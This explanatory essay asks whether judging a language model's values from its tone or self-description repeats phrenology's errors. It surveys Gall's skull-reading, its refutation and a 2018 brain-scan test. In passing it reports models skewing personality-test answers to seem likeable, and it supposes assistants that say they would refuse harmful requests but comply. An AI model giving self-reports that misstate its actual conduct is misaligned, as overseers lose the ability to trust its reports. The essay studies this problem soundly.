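# Does phrenology warn against reading a language model's values from its style or self-description?

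## What makes an outward sign good evidence of a disposition

Phrenology was the practice of judging a person's character and abilities from the bumps on the skull. The German physician Franz Joseph Gall proposed it in 1796. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) dates its popularity to the 1830s and 1840s, particularly in the United States, where the physician Charles Caldwell used it to argue for white superiority. Scientists now class it as a pseudoscience.

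A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. People who rely on a model want to know what it values, meaning what it will do in practice. They may want to know whether it will help someone cause harm, or flatter a user who needs correcting. Nobody can observe a value directly, so people judge mostly by the model's tone, its opinions and its answers to questions about its principles. Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, reported how ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and other models performed on personality tests that psychologists wrote for humans. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) survey a research field that measures the personality and values of models in this way.

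Reading a language model's values from its style or self-description resembles phrenology in that both infer an inward trait from an outward feature. That alone does not make the inference bad, since doctors infer diseases from symptoms. Its reliability depends on how closely the feature tracks the trait, which researchers can test.

### Machines that read people, and people who read machines

Critics of AI already use the label "digital phrenology" for a different practice, training software to predict sexual orientation, personality or criminality from photographs of faces. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) review such studies in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*. Critics also call this work "physiognomic AI", after physiognomy, the much older art of reading character from the face. Stark and Hutson's definition of physiognomic AI, which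 *Facing Identity* (2024) quotes, covers software that infers a person's character, capabilities or future from physical or behavioural characteristics. Companies sell such software, and Andrews and colleagues mention one tool whose makers told defence contractors that it could predict "terrorism" and "bingo playing".

Chat models can also judge character from faces. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed four models pairs of faces and asked which person was more competent or, for one of the models, more trustworthy. The models tended to pick the same faces as people do.

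In all these cases a machine assesses a person, whereas people trying to learn a model's values are assessing a machine from its text. Misreading a face can lose that person a job, while misreading a model mainly endangers whoever trusts it. The face-reading studies are still useful because several of them show how a sign can appear to work when nobody has checked it properly.

### Where a chat model's manner comes from

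Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", for which "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular manner of its own. But predicting documents well requires some model of the people in them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had a base model continue a story about a woman who wants a job reference from an ex-colleague, unaware that he is after the same job. A plausible continuation depends on keeping track of what each of them wants and knows.

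A developer can get a base model to converse by placing the user's question inside a script. Shanahan describes a hidden preface that introduces the text as a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent. The model then fills in the agent's lines.

Post-training later turns this rough arrangement into a product. Developers supply many dialogues and adjust the network to make replies they prefer more likely and replies they dislike less likely. The result is a persona, the character a model presents in its text, with its manner, opinions and apparent aims. The persona selection model, which gives Marks and colleagues' paper its title, is the view that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the base model can simulate.

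Some of this training is meant to shape a model's manner. Anthropic trains its model Claude "to respond warmly and empathetically". RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers craft a model's traits, values and manner, mentions pipelines that remove stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data.

Training also shapes self-description. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and character the company hopes Claude will have, including "playful wit". Anthropic explains that Claude models use the document to construct training data, including conversations where it might be relevant, replies in line with its values, and rankings of possible replies. So when a user asks Claude what it cares about and Claude says honesty and the good of others, the answer matches the document at least partly because Anthropic trained for the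 match. Anthropic warns of a "gap between intention and reality", and the constitution says Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate.

Other self-descriptions seem to be left over from pre-training. Asked why humans crave sugar, one Claude model wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues attribute such remarks to the human characters in the training text.

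A model's self-description may still be true. Training that leads a model to say "I care about honesty" may also lead it to behave honestly, or it may only lead it to say so, and we can't tell which from the statement alone.

### Dispositions and proxies

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, because it would break if someone dropped it. Here, a model's values are dispositions that guide its choices across situations. This definition doesn't require a model to believe or feel anything. Shanahan doubts that a simple question-answering system built on a language model has beliefs, but such a system can still have a stable tendency to refuse certain requests.

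A surface sign is an observable feature that people take as evidence of something hidden, such as a bump on the skull, a friendly tone or a questionnaire answer. A proxy is a sign that someone measures in place of the thing they want to know. One kind is the self-report, which is what a person or model says about its own traits, values or likely behaviour.

Reliability and validity are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated, while validity is how well it tracks what it is supposed to measure. A tape measure is highly reliable because it gives nearly the same figure for a skull every time, but that figure may have nothing to do with the owner's honesty. Judgements of character from faces have the same defect. Lehr and colleagues note that particular facial features reliably draw the same character judgements from different people, including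 the youngest children tested, and that these judgements have little or no basis in reality.

Questionnaires for models can go wrong in this way too. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately stable when the researchers varied the questions and prompts, but they did not match the models' behavior in realistic tasks and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

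According to *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), a questionnaire score that does not reflect a disposition may instead reflect the developer's training aims, the wording of the prompt, a habit of refusing, or uncertainty about whether a question written for humans applies to a machine. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A test of sycophancy should not merely measure politeness, because a polite model may still contradict its user constantly.

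### Measuring the strength of a link

Researchers usually express the link between a sign and a behaviour as a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

In a hypothetical test, five models each rate their own caution from 1 to 5. A researcher then sends each model five risky requests and counts its refusals.

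| Model | Self-rated caution | Requests refused | Forecast from self-rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The average self-rating and the average number of refusals are both 3. Multiplying each model's differences from these two averages together, then adding up the results for all the models, gives 8. The largest total possible with this much spread in the two columns is 10, so r = 8/10 = 0.8.

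The square of r is easier to interpret than r, because it is the fraction of squared error that the self-ratings remove. Guessing 3 refusals for every model, without using the self-ratings, gives squared errors that sum to 10. The best straight-line forecast from the self-ratings, in the fourth column, lowers that sum to 3.6. This is a 64% reduction, so r² is 0.64. Statisticians call this the share of variance that the sign accounts for.

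Real correlations are much lower. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in people, broad personality traits rarely predict a specific behaviour at better than about r = 0.20, which is 4% of the variance. A stated intention to do one particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47, or 22% of the variance. An insurer could still use a correlation of 0.20. If half of a large group takes some risk, and half the group scores high on a relevant trait, then 60% of the high scorers take the risk, compared with 40% of the low scorers. But a correlation that low is a poor basis for trusting one individual, such as a particular model.

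Small samples are a further problem. With five models, an r at least as far from zero as 0.8 would occur by chance about one time in ten if there were no link. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, compared 14 models' answers to fixed-option questionnaires with their behaviour. It found no sign of a link (median r = 0.01), but the 95% interval, from −0.47 to 0.61, does not rule out a fairly strong one.

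### Four tests

An outward sign is good evidence of a disposition to the extent that it meets four conditions. First, someone has measured the disposition independently of the sign. Second, the link between the sign and the disposition holds in new cases. Third, the sign predicts the disposition more accurately than a guess made without it. Fourth, the link still holds when someone has a reason to alter the sign.

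The disposition has to be measured independently of the sign, and some published work fails to do this. Andrews and colleagues describe a study that sorted faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" with a reported accuracy of 89.5%. The study used pictures collected from the web and did not disclose the basis for the labels. If whoever assigned the labels went by how people looked, the software learned only to reproduce that person's impressions. Checking one questionnaire against another is the equivalent mistake with language models, because the same training shaped the answers to both. The independent measure has to be what the model does when it actually receives the relevant request.

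Testing a sign on new cases can show whether its link to a disposition exists only in the data where someone found it. Andrews and colleagues describe a team that built a lie detector for video job interviews and reported high accuracy on the study's four participants, but four people's habits of blinking and fidgeting are no guide to other people's.

For a language model, even a new conversation can count as a new case. Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific behaviours, then gave them tasks that called for those behaviours. When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40, excluding a test of implicit bias for which theory predicted a reversed link. When the task was in a separate conversation, the link for sycophancy collapsed. A model that can see its earlier answers can match its behaviour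 to them. A company that questions a model before releasing it needs the answers to predict how it will behave in conversations where nobody has asked those questions.

A sign should predict a disposition better than a guess made without it, but a high accuracy figure often obscures whether it does. Suppose a researcher asks 100 assistants what they would do if they received a certain harmful request, and all 100 answer "I would refuse". When they then receive the request, 90 refuse and 10 comply. The answers are 90% accurate, but they don't show self-knowledge, because the assistants that complied gave the same answer as those that refused. Anyone who knew the base rate, the share of assistants that refuse, could have matched that accuracy without asking any questions, by guessing that every assistant would refuse. Even random answers would do nearly as well. If each assistant had a 90%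 chance of answering "refuse" regardless of what it was going to do, about 82 of the 100 answers would be right.

Accuracy can also understate how informative a sign is. Suppose instead that 85 of the 90 refusers predict refusal, and 5 of the 10 compliers say that they would comply. The number of right answers is again 90, no better than the blind guess. But of the 10 assistants that answered "I would comply", 5 from each group, half do comply, compared with a tenth of assistants in general. A safety team would want to know which 10 those were. The better measure of a sign is how far each answer shifts the odds.

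The same test applies when people already hold other information. If they know a graduate's grades, a personality score adds something only if it makes their forecast of the graduate's career more accurate than grades alone would. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, reports on software that infers such scores from photographs of MBA graduates. The article's argument is that the scores add something to forecasts of career success because they had little correlation with grades or admission-test results. Low correlation with grades can't show that by itself, because a coin toss has no correlation with grades either.

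An outward sign is weaker evidence of a disposition when someone has a motive to change the sign and can do so without changing the disposition. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century critic of physiognomy quoted by Andrews and colleagues, jokingly asked whether a man with an ordinary nose would start to enjoy other people's misfortunes if someone pressed it flat. Few people could reshape their skulls to please a phrenologist, but developers can directly change how a model phrases its answers. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in the model. The constitution also allows Claude to vary its tone between contexts, while its values are supposed to stay fixed.

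An outward sign can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* describes research in which GPT-4, now an old model, gave answers lower in neuroticism and higher in extraversion when it was asked several test questions at once. The proposed explanation is that models learn from human feedback, and people reward likeable replies. The same feedback may also have improved the model's conduct, but we can't tell from its likeable answers. To find out, a researcher has to record how the model replies when the likeable reply and the good one differ, for example when a user hopes to hear that a worrying symptom is nothing.

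## Gall's skull readings and why they persuaded people

Franz Joseph Gall took his medical degree in 1785 and built a successful private practice in Vienna. His connections gave him access to the city's new general hospital and insane asylum, where he could watch patients and later dissect their brains. In 1796 he began to lecture at home on what the shape of a head reveals about its owner. Two years later a literary journal published a letter in which he reduced his system to seven premises. Van Wyhe (2002) translates them from the German in *The authority of human nature*.

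### The chain from brain to bump

Gall's reasoning has five links.

1. The brain is the organ of the mind. Gall held that people and animals are born with their aptitudes and tendencies, and that these have their seat in the brain.
2. The brain consists of separate organs, one for each faculty. A faculty, in Gall's sense, is an inborn mental power or inclination, such as caution or love of offspring. Because the faculties are independent of one another, he wrote, "they must have their seat in various and independent parts of the brain".
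3. An organ's size measures its power. Gall did not list this among the seven premises, but without it a bump would say nothing about how strong a faculty is.
4. The skull takes the shape of the organs beneath it. Gall claimed this for every age from infancy on, though only "so far as the outer surface of the skull and the inner coincide".
5. A trained observer can therefore read a person's aptitudes and tendencies by looking at the head or feeling it.

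The first link was old, as Gall himself admitted, and the second was at least respectable. Young's *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century* quotes the physiologist Prochaska, who wrote in Vienna in 1784 that different parts of the brain probably serve different faculties, but that nobody had yet found out which. An educated listener in 1800 could accept that much without being credulous.

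Confidence in the early links does not justify equal confidence in the last one. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of being true when the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Gall, Spurzheim and the popularisers

Much of what people now picture as phrenology is the work of Gall's successors. Johann Gaspar Spurzheim, a young medical student, joined Gall in 1804 and dissected brains at the lectures. They travelled and published together until they parted in 1813. Gall listed 27 faculties, and Spurzheim added eight. Spurzheim's longer list is the one on most phrenology heads, the model heads with labelled regions, according to *Franz Joseph Gall (1758-1828), a founding father of phrenology* (Neurocritic, 2016). Gall often gave a faculty several names because he was unsure exactly what it did, but Spurzheim preferred to name each one confidently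 with a single word.

They also disagreed about substance. Spurzheim treated hope and conscience as separate faculties, which Gall did not, and he found three organs of religion where Gall had found one. The two men had made their observations together for years, but they had no way to tell from their method which was right.

Hektoen International credits Spurzheim with the word "phrenology", but van Wyhe traces its use for Gall's system to Thomas Forster, an English naturalist, in 1815. Gall disliked the word. Travelling lecturers such as George Combe in Britain and Orson Fowler in the United States took the later version of the system to a much wider public.

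### How Gall located the organs

By his own account, Gall noticed an outward sign of talent first and found the mechanism later. At school he saw that the boys who learned most easily by heart had "large prominent eyes", and he later noticed the same among his fellow university students. He could not believe this was an accident. He reasoned that if a good memory had an outward sign, other talents might too, so he began to study the heads of people with any marked ability.

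Gall decided only later, while studying medicine, that heads differ in shape because brains do. W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall* explains that he therefore placed the organ of verbal memory in the frontal lobes directly behind the eyes, where an enlarged organ would push the eyes forward. He used anatomy to support a conclusion he already held. The encyclopedia entry *Gall, Franz Joseph* points out that he had set out his main argument two years before he undertook detailed dissection.

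Gall's observation about eyes may have been accurate even if prominent eyes had no connection with good memory. If 20 of 100 pupils have good memories and 30 have prominent eyes, about 6 would have both by chance.

| | Prominent eyes | Ordinary eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Good memory | 6 | 14 |
| Ordinary memory | 24 | 56 |

Prominent eyes are equally common in both rows, at 30%. But a boy who suspects a link will meet six classmates who fit it, and he will probably remember them. To test the link, he has to count the other 94 as well. Young concludes that Gall's method encouraged him to form a hypothesis but gave him no means of testing it: "He could find supporting observations, but he could not falsify it."

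Gall's skull collection had the same defect on a larger scale. From about 1792 he sought out the skulls of people with an unusual degree of some trait, such as bravery, cunning or cold-blooded murder. Vienna's minister of police helped him get criminals' skulls. By 1802 he had 300 human skulls and 120 plaster casts, which was impressive evidence by the standards of the time. But he couldn't tell from murderers' skulls alone whether the features they shared were also found in bakers and clerks.

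The collection also influenced which faculties Gall believed in. Van Wyhe observes that they reflect the asylums, schools and prisons where Gall made many of his first generalisations, and the peculiarities of his own patients. This is why Gall's faculties included murder and larceny as well as memory and musical talent.

Other placements rested on stereotypes about groups of people. Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, describe how phrenologists located Amativeness, the faculty of sexual feeling, by probing the heads of "emotional" young women and recent widows. For Combativeness, they looked for flat regions on the heads of supposedly peaceable "Hindoos and Ceylonese". The phrenologists relied on each group's reputation without measuring its members' behaviour, so if a reputation was false, they put the organ in the wrong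 place. They would then misread the heads of other people they examined, judging anyone with a flat region there to be peaceable because of a stereotype.

### Why the readings seemed to work

Between March 1805 and October 1807 Gall lectured in more than fifty cities across Europe, sometimes to hundreds of people. He spoke surrounded by tables of skulls, casts and wax models of brains. Berlin struck three medals in his honour. He also visited prisons and asylums along the way, and German periodicals reported that his readings of the inmates were uncannily accurate.

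Some of those readings may well have been accurate, but a visitor to a prison who guesses "theft" will often be right without examining a skull. Gall was also very good at judging people by ordinary means. In *Phrenology Examined*, an attack on the doctrine, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens quotes Gall's advice on sounding out a stranger's character: "Set him to talking about his childhood and boyhood". Gall would ask about games, schoolboy exploits and quarrels with brothers and sisters, because few people think of hiding anything on those subjects. He would change topics until one of them interested the other person. Flourens concluded that Gall's descriptions of people owed more to these observations than to the bumps on their skulls. To show how much the skull contributed, Gall would have had to read it without meeting its owner or knowing the owner's history.

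In his lectures, Gall often used people whose talents the audience already knew. The philosopher Henrik Steffens, a critic of Gall, described a lecture at Halle in 1805 that Goethe attended. When Gall spoke of heads in which all the organs are in harmony and none stands out, the whole room turned to look at Goethe. When he came to the organ of language, which he placed above the eyes near the root of the nose, the philologist Friedrich August Wolf took off his spectacles and turned his face from side to side for the audience. Everyone there already knew that Wolf was a master of languages and Goethe a genius. If a bump is a sign of talent and the absence of any outstanding bump is a sign of universal genius, the theory will fit a famous man's head whatever its shape.

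Gall's skill as an anatomist also helped persuade people. He traced the brain's fibres from one part to the next instead of using the usual method of cutting it into slices, and even Flourens called him a great anatomist. This work had little bearing on his claims about the skull. Georges Cuvier, who reported on it to the Institute of France in 1808, thought it necessary to tell the public that Gall's findings about the brain's structure could be true or false without affecting his doctrine. People who had watched an expert dissection had good reason to trust Gall on nerve fibres, and they could easily have extended that trust to his skull readings.

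Gall's faculties were broad enough to fit many people. In the list that Parker Jones and colleagues use, one faculty covers "larceny, sense of property", so a thief and a careful shopkeeper could both confirm it. Another covers pride, arrogance and love of authority. Gall even assigned human pride and some animals' fondness for high places to the same part of the brain, though he admitted that the connection astonished him. An observer who knows the person can nearly always find some part of such a broad description that applies.

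Flourens also objected to how Gall explained talents. When Gall saw a man with a talent for music, he credited him with a faculty of music and took the faculty to explain the talent. "Your faculty is only a word", Flourens replied, because it named the talent without explaining it. That criticism is fair, but a label that explains nothing can still be useful if people can use it to predict what someone will do.

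### How phrenologists explained away a bad case

Gall's theory gave him an explanation when a person's head and character did not match. He held that people act on their most numerous and most powerful motives, and that a more energetic organ supplies a stronger motive. A large organ might therefore have no visible effect on behavior if another organ supplied a stronger motive.

In a made-up case, a phrenologist finds that a schoolmaster has a large organ of murder and expects him to be violent, but the neighbours say he has never been violent. The phrenologist then examines the head again for an organ that could have restrained the impulse, such as benevolence, circumspection, religion, friendship or love of offspring. He finds that circumspection is large, concludes that the schoolmaster has violent inclinations but is too cautious to act on them, and counts the case as confirming both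 organs.

If each of those five restraining organs is large in a third of all heads, independently of the others and of the person's character, then at least one is large in 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, of heads. The phrenologist can therefore explain away a failed reading about 87% of the time, even if bumps have nothing to do with behaviour. In the other 13% of cases, he can say that nobody has ever provoked the schoolmaster enough.

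Motives can compete, and a timid person with a bad temper may well behave better than a bold person with the same temper. The phrenologist's mistake is to consult the second organ only after learning how the schoolmaster behaves. If he had first fixed a rule for weighing the organ of murder against the organ of circumspection, then applied it to strangers' heads, the results could have counted against him. People who judge a language model by its manner can make the same mistake. If a warm-sounding model refuses a dangerous request, they may say it cares about the victims, and if it complies, they may say it was eager to please.

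Flourens records that phrenologists also rescued their claims by changing what a faculty meant. Gall had located the instinct of murder in a part of the brain that he supposed only carnivorous animals had. The same part was then found in plant-eaters, which was evidence against his claim. But Spurzheim had renamed the faculty "destructiveness", and a sheep could be said to destroy the grass it eats. The French physician François Broussais defended this argument in earnest, insisting that herbivores "effect a real destruction among plants".

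Spurzheim renamed many of Gall's faculties because he thought a name should describe the underlying power rather than one of the actions it leads to, so he may not have chosen this name to protect the theory from counterexamples. But it had that effect. A plant-eater with that part of the brain would have contradicted Gall's original claim. After the change, any animal that ate anything had the faculty, so no discovery about grazing animals could count against the theory.

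### Flourens and the animals

To learn what each part of the brain does, Flourens removed part of the brain from a living animal, such as a pigeon or a rabbit, and observed what the animal could no longer do. This method did not depend on anyone's reputation. W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* lists scientists' respect for these experiments as one reason for their hostility to phrenology.

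Gall was particularly confident in placing the instinct of propagation, which Spurzheim called Amativeness, in the cerebellum, the smaller structure at the back and base of the brain. He placed love of offspring in the posterior lobes. He recommended that young naturalists start with these two organs because they were so easy to recognise. But when Flourens removed the cerebellum, the animal lost only its power of locomotion. Flourens also objected that birds and most mammals have no posterior lobes, yet look after their young.

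Flourens also cut slices from the front, back, top and sides of the cerebral hemispheres, the large paired structures that make up most of the human brain. An animal could lose a considerable amount from any of these areas and keep all its faculties. This was a serious problem for Gall's theory, which placed every organ on the brain's surface. Gall had put them there partly for convenience. He wrote that solving his problem "supposes the organs of the soul to be situated at the surface", since organs deep in the brain could hardly leave a mark on the skull.

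As Flourens cut away more of the hemispheres, the animal's intelligence faded gradually and then disappeared, and perception, judgement and will seemed to him to go together. This led him to his own theory, that the hemispheres work as a single undivided organ. He supported it with an argument from Descartes, to whose memory he dedicated the book, that the mind can't have parts because each of us is conscious of being one self. But we can't infer from a person's feeling of being one self how the brain divides up its work. The experiments were also less decisive than he thought, because birds and rabbits have a fairly simple cortex (the outer layer of the hemispheres) and no speech to lose.

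### Broca and Wernicke

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca showed that the brain has a centre for speech. His patient had damage in the left frontal lobe and could no longer produce language but could still understand it. This contradicted Flourens's claim that "when one faculty disappears, all the faculties disappear". The German physician Carl Wernicke later identified a second language area, further back, where damage mainly impairs understanding.

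Gall was right that a mental ability can depend on a particular part of the brain, and Flourens was wrong to deny it. But Parker Jones and colleagues note that the two language areas lie to the side, roughly around the ear, whereas later phrenologists put their organ of Language below the eye. Gall did have the right lobe for one of the areas, since he placed verbal memory towards the front of the brain. However, he chose that location because of prominent eyes, which have nothing to do with where the language area lies.

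Broca and Wernicke did better because they compared a patient's lost ability with damage they could see in the brain itself. Gall inferred the organ from the skull, and he usually chose the skull because he already had an opinion about its owner.

### Which links held

Later science has confirmed the first link in Gall's argument, that the brain is the organ of the mind. This includes the emotions, which was less obvious in Gall's day than it is now. In 1799 the anatomist Xavier Bichat still maintained that the brain was the seat of the intellect but not of the passions.

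The second link partly held. Different regions of the brain do contribute to different functions, and Parker Jones and colleagues call phrenology's version of this idea prescient. But the functions turned out to be things like producing speech or coordinating movement, not vanity or a sense of property. Later researchers abandoned Gall's list and map, apart from what Young calls "some very lucky guesses". Young still gives Gall a good deal of credit for insisting that people find out what the brain does by observing behaviour, at a time when philosophers divided up the mind by speculation. A 1965 *British Medical Journal* editorial, quoted in Hektoen International, called it a paradox of science that a valid theory can begin from erroneous data.

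Gall never made the third link, from size to power, testable. Flourens pointed out that Gall sometimes described an organ as a bundle of fibres and sometimes as a single fibre, and that the brain has too few bundles and far too many fibres to make 27 organs. Without fixed boundaries for the organs, nobody could measure their size. A looser claim about whole brains was more plausible. Flourens himself accepted that mammals are the most intelligent animals and that, other things being equal, they have the largest hemispheres. But that does not show that a man with a larger patch of brain in one place is more cautious than his neighbour.

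The fourth link failed. The skull varies in thickness, so its outer surface does not follow the brain's, as Whonamedit, a dictionary of medical eponyms, explains. The inside of the skull does carry an impression of the brain's folds, but a phrenologist can feel only the outside. Gall acknowledged that the two layers of bone are not always parallel. He claimed to have been the first to say that the outer surface can't show exactly how far certain folds have developed, but he kept assigning faculties to regions of the skull.

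Without that link, Gall had no reason to expect the fifth to hold. Bumps could still have been a useful sign of character for some reason he never thought of. Testing this meant comparing many people's heads with separate information about how they live. Parker Jones and colleagues eventually did so with brain scans and found no relationship between the two.

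## The 2018 test of phrenology with brain scans

Parker Jones and two colleagues, all brain-imaging researchers at Oxford, had the idea for their test in a pub and wrote it up partly as a joke, but their methods were serious. They used data from all 5,724 people in the first public release of UK Biobank's imaging study, which aims to scan 100,000 volunteers and also collects questionnaires and cognitive tests.

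Parker Jones and colleagues took software that brain researchers usually use to remove the scalp from scans and used it to extract the scalp instead. They covered each head with a mesh of 40,962 points, aligned the heads so that each point fell on the same place for everyone, and calculated how far the surface bulged or dipped there. They averaged the results over about 5 mm and ignored everything below the nose, as phrenologists usually did.

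UK Biobank had not asked participants about Gall's faculties, so the researchers chose stand-ins from the questions it did ask. They found one for 23 of the 27 faculties. The four without one were memory for people, mimicry, religious feeling and perseverance.

| Gall's faculty | Stand-in from UK Biobank | In the final analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse to propagation (Amativeness) | Lifetime number of sexual partners | Yes |
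| Murder, carnivorousness (Destructiveness) | How often the person eats beef | Yes |
| Circumspection (Cautiousness) | How seldom the person drinks alcohol | Yes |
| Valour, self-defence (Combativeness) | Working as a lawyer or judge | No |

For each stand-in, the researchers tested whether people who differed on it also differed in scalp curvature at any point, after adjusting for age and sex.

### Why they tested two links

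Gall assumed that the size of a patch of brain reflects the strength of a trait, and that the shape of the skull follows the shape of the brain. Comparing people's skulls with their lives tests both assumptions together, so if the comparison finds no link, we can't tell which assumption is wrong.

A positive result would be ambiguous too. Parker Jones and colleagues point out that good nutrition in childhood might both help the skull grow and raise intelligence scores. Head shape would then correlate with the scores even if no brain organ had pushed on the skull.

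They therefore separately compared the scalp with the brain beneath it, measuring how much folded brain surface was packed into the area below each point on the scalp. If expanding brain tissue pushed the skull outwards, scalp curvature should have varied with this measure. This tests Gall's theory only approximately, because phrenologists thought the pressure came from individual folds.

They did not test the link between brain and behaviour, on the grounds that neuroscientists already knew of many such relationships.

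### Correcting for thousands of tests

Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That threshold works for a single test, but with 40,962 points on the head, about 2,050 would pass by chance for each faculty, even if bumps on the head were unrelated to it. Neighbouring points have similar curvature, so the false positives would tend to form patches that look a lot like phrenological organs on a map of the head.

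The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. MRC CBU's *Thresholding with Random Field Theory*, a tutorial for brain-imaging researchers, explains that this can be too strict when the tests aren't independent. Its example is a square image made of 16,384 independent random numbers. The threshold has to be 4.52 standard deviations above the average for only 5 such images in 100 to contain a false positive. Dividing the image into 256 blocks and replacing every number with its block's average (rescaled to keep the same spread) still leaves 16,384 numbers, but only 256 of them are independent. The right threshold falls to 3.55, and keeping the old one would miss real effects.

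Smoothing a scan blends neighbouring points in a similar way, but it leaves no distinct blocks to count. Random field theory instead uses the smoothness of the image to estimate how many separate patches would rise above a given height by chance. The researcher sets the threshold at the height where that expected number is 0.05. For a smoothed version of the tutorial's image, the threshold is 4.06.

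Parker Jones and colleagues used this method across the scalp, then applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of faculties. With eleven faculties, this correction lowers the allowed false-positive rate for each one from 5% to about 0.45%.

To show what can happen without these precautions, they printed the uncorrected map for number of sexual partners and labelled one patch the "frontal horn". Nothing on the map was significant after correction. The patch was also in the wrong place, since phrenologists had put Amativeness at the back of the head.

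The researchers compare their map to a well-known brain-imaging study of a dead salmon. That scan showed clusters of apparent brain activity before correction and none after. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) note that people still cite the salmon as proof that brain imaging is unreliable, probably because the salmon study's only figure shows the uncorrected result.

### The results

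The authors report "no statistically significant or meaningful effects" in a results section one sentence long. They suggest that an accurate phrenology bust would be blank.

Brain folding explained almost none of the variation in scalp curvature, but the exact figure is unclear. According to the caption, the strongest effects explain about ".025%" of the variance and leave "97.5%" unexplained, but these figures do not add up to 100%. The explained share is either 0.025%, which would leave 99.975% unexplained, or 2.5%.

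The more likely figure is 2.5%. If the share of variance explained were 0.025%, the correlation would be about 0.016, and with 5,724 people chance would produce a larger one at nearly a quarter of the points. The strongest correlation anywhere on the head should therefore be well above that. A share of 2.5% means a correlation of about 0.16, which is too large to be a fluke in a sample of this size but could still be a measurement error. The strongest effects were around the face, and the researchers thought they were probably an artefact. On either figure, feeling a bump would tell someone almost nothing about the folds below.

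### How much the null result rules out

The published result covers fewer faculties than its publicity suggested. The Conversation's *Neuroscientists put the dubious theory of phrenology through rigorous testing*, written by a colleague of the researchers, reports that they found no correlation for 23 traits. But the researchers dropped twelve of the 23 before the final analysis. For eleven of them, the stand-in was an occupation, such as poet or banker, that too few volunteers had. The twelfth was mechanical skill, for which the stand-in was grip strength. Since grip strength is not an occupation, mechanical skill may have been listed as dropped by mistake, so the final analysis covered eleven faculties, or possibly twelve.

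For those eleven, the sample was large enough to detect quite weak links. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, calculated that a study needs about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 after a strict correction. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so 5,724 people would be enough for a correlation of about 0.08. Any stronger link would probably have shown up. If half of a large group eats a lot of beef, and half has a raised bump in some spot, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of the people with the bump eat a lot of beef, compared with 46% of the others. That difference is too small to be useful for judging a person.

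The study is weaker evidence about the faculties themselves, because some of the stand-ins for them were poor. The authors admit that they made the matches "in a spirit of *mirth*". Suppose eating beef has a correlation of only 0.2 with a destructive character, and a bump is related to eating beef only through that character. The correlation between the bump and eating beef is then 0.2 times the correlation between the bump and the character. Even if the bump had a correlation of 0.4 with destructiveness, which would make it a better sign than most personality tests, its correlation with eating beef would be only 0.08, which the study could easily have missed.

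The volunteers were between 45 and 78, with an average age of 62, which made some stand-ins worse. The stand-in for parental love was whether the person lived with relatives such as children or parents, but many devoted parents of 62 have children who left home years ago. Answers for another stand-in, the number of sexual partners, ran as high as 1,000. The researchers kept all the answers in the analysis, though a few extreme values can distort a straight-line fit.

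Neuroskeptic, in *Debunking Phrenology with 21st Century Methods*, was surprised that the test found no links at all. Skull shape varies between ethnic groups, some of the life measures probably do too, and the 2018 paper doesn't mention adjusting for ancestry. But failing to adjust would be more likely to create a false link than to hide a real one, so it gives little reason to doubt the null result.

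I therefore treat the study as strong evidence that bumps are useless for predicting these eleven facts about older British adults. It is weaker evidence about Gall's faculties, and no evidence about the twelve faculties the researchers dropped.

### Finding where the chain breaks

In the scalp comparison, local bumps were almost unrelated to the folds beneath them, but the overall shape of the head does vary with the shape of the brain. Goovaerts, Naqvi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced insights into the genetic architecture of 3D cranial vault shape*, also measured the outside of the head, and compared it with brain shape in 1,969 children aged nine and ten. Brain shape explained 40.6% of the variation in the shape of the cranial vault, the part of the head that encloses the brain. A long brain therefore tends to sit in a long head. Gall, however, needed a local match between head and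 brain, because he assigned each faculty to its own small region.

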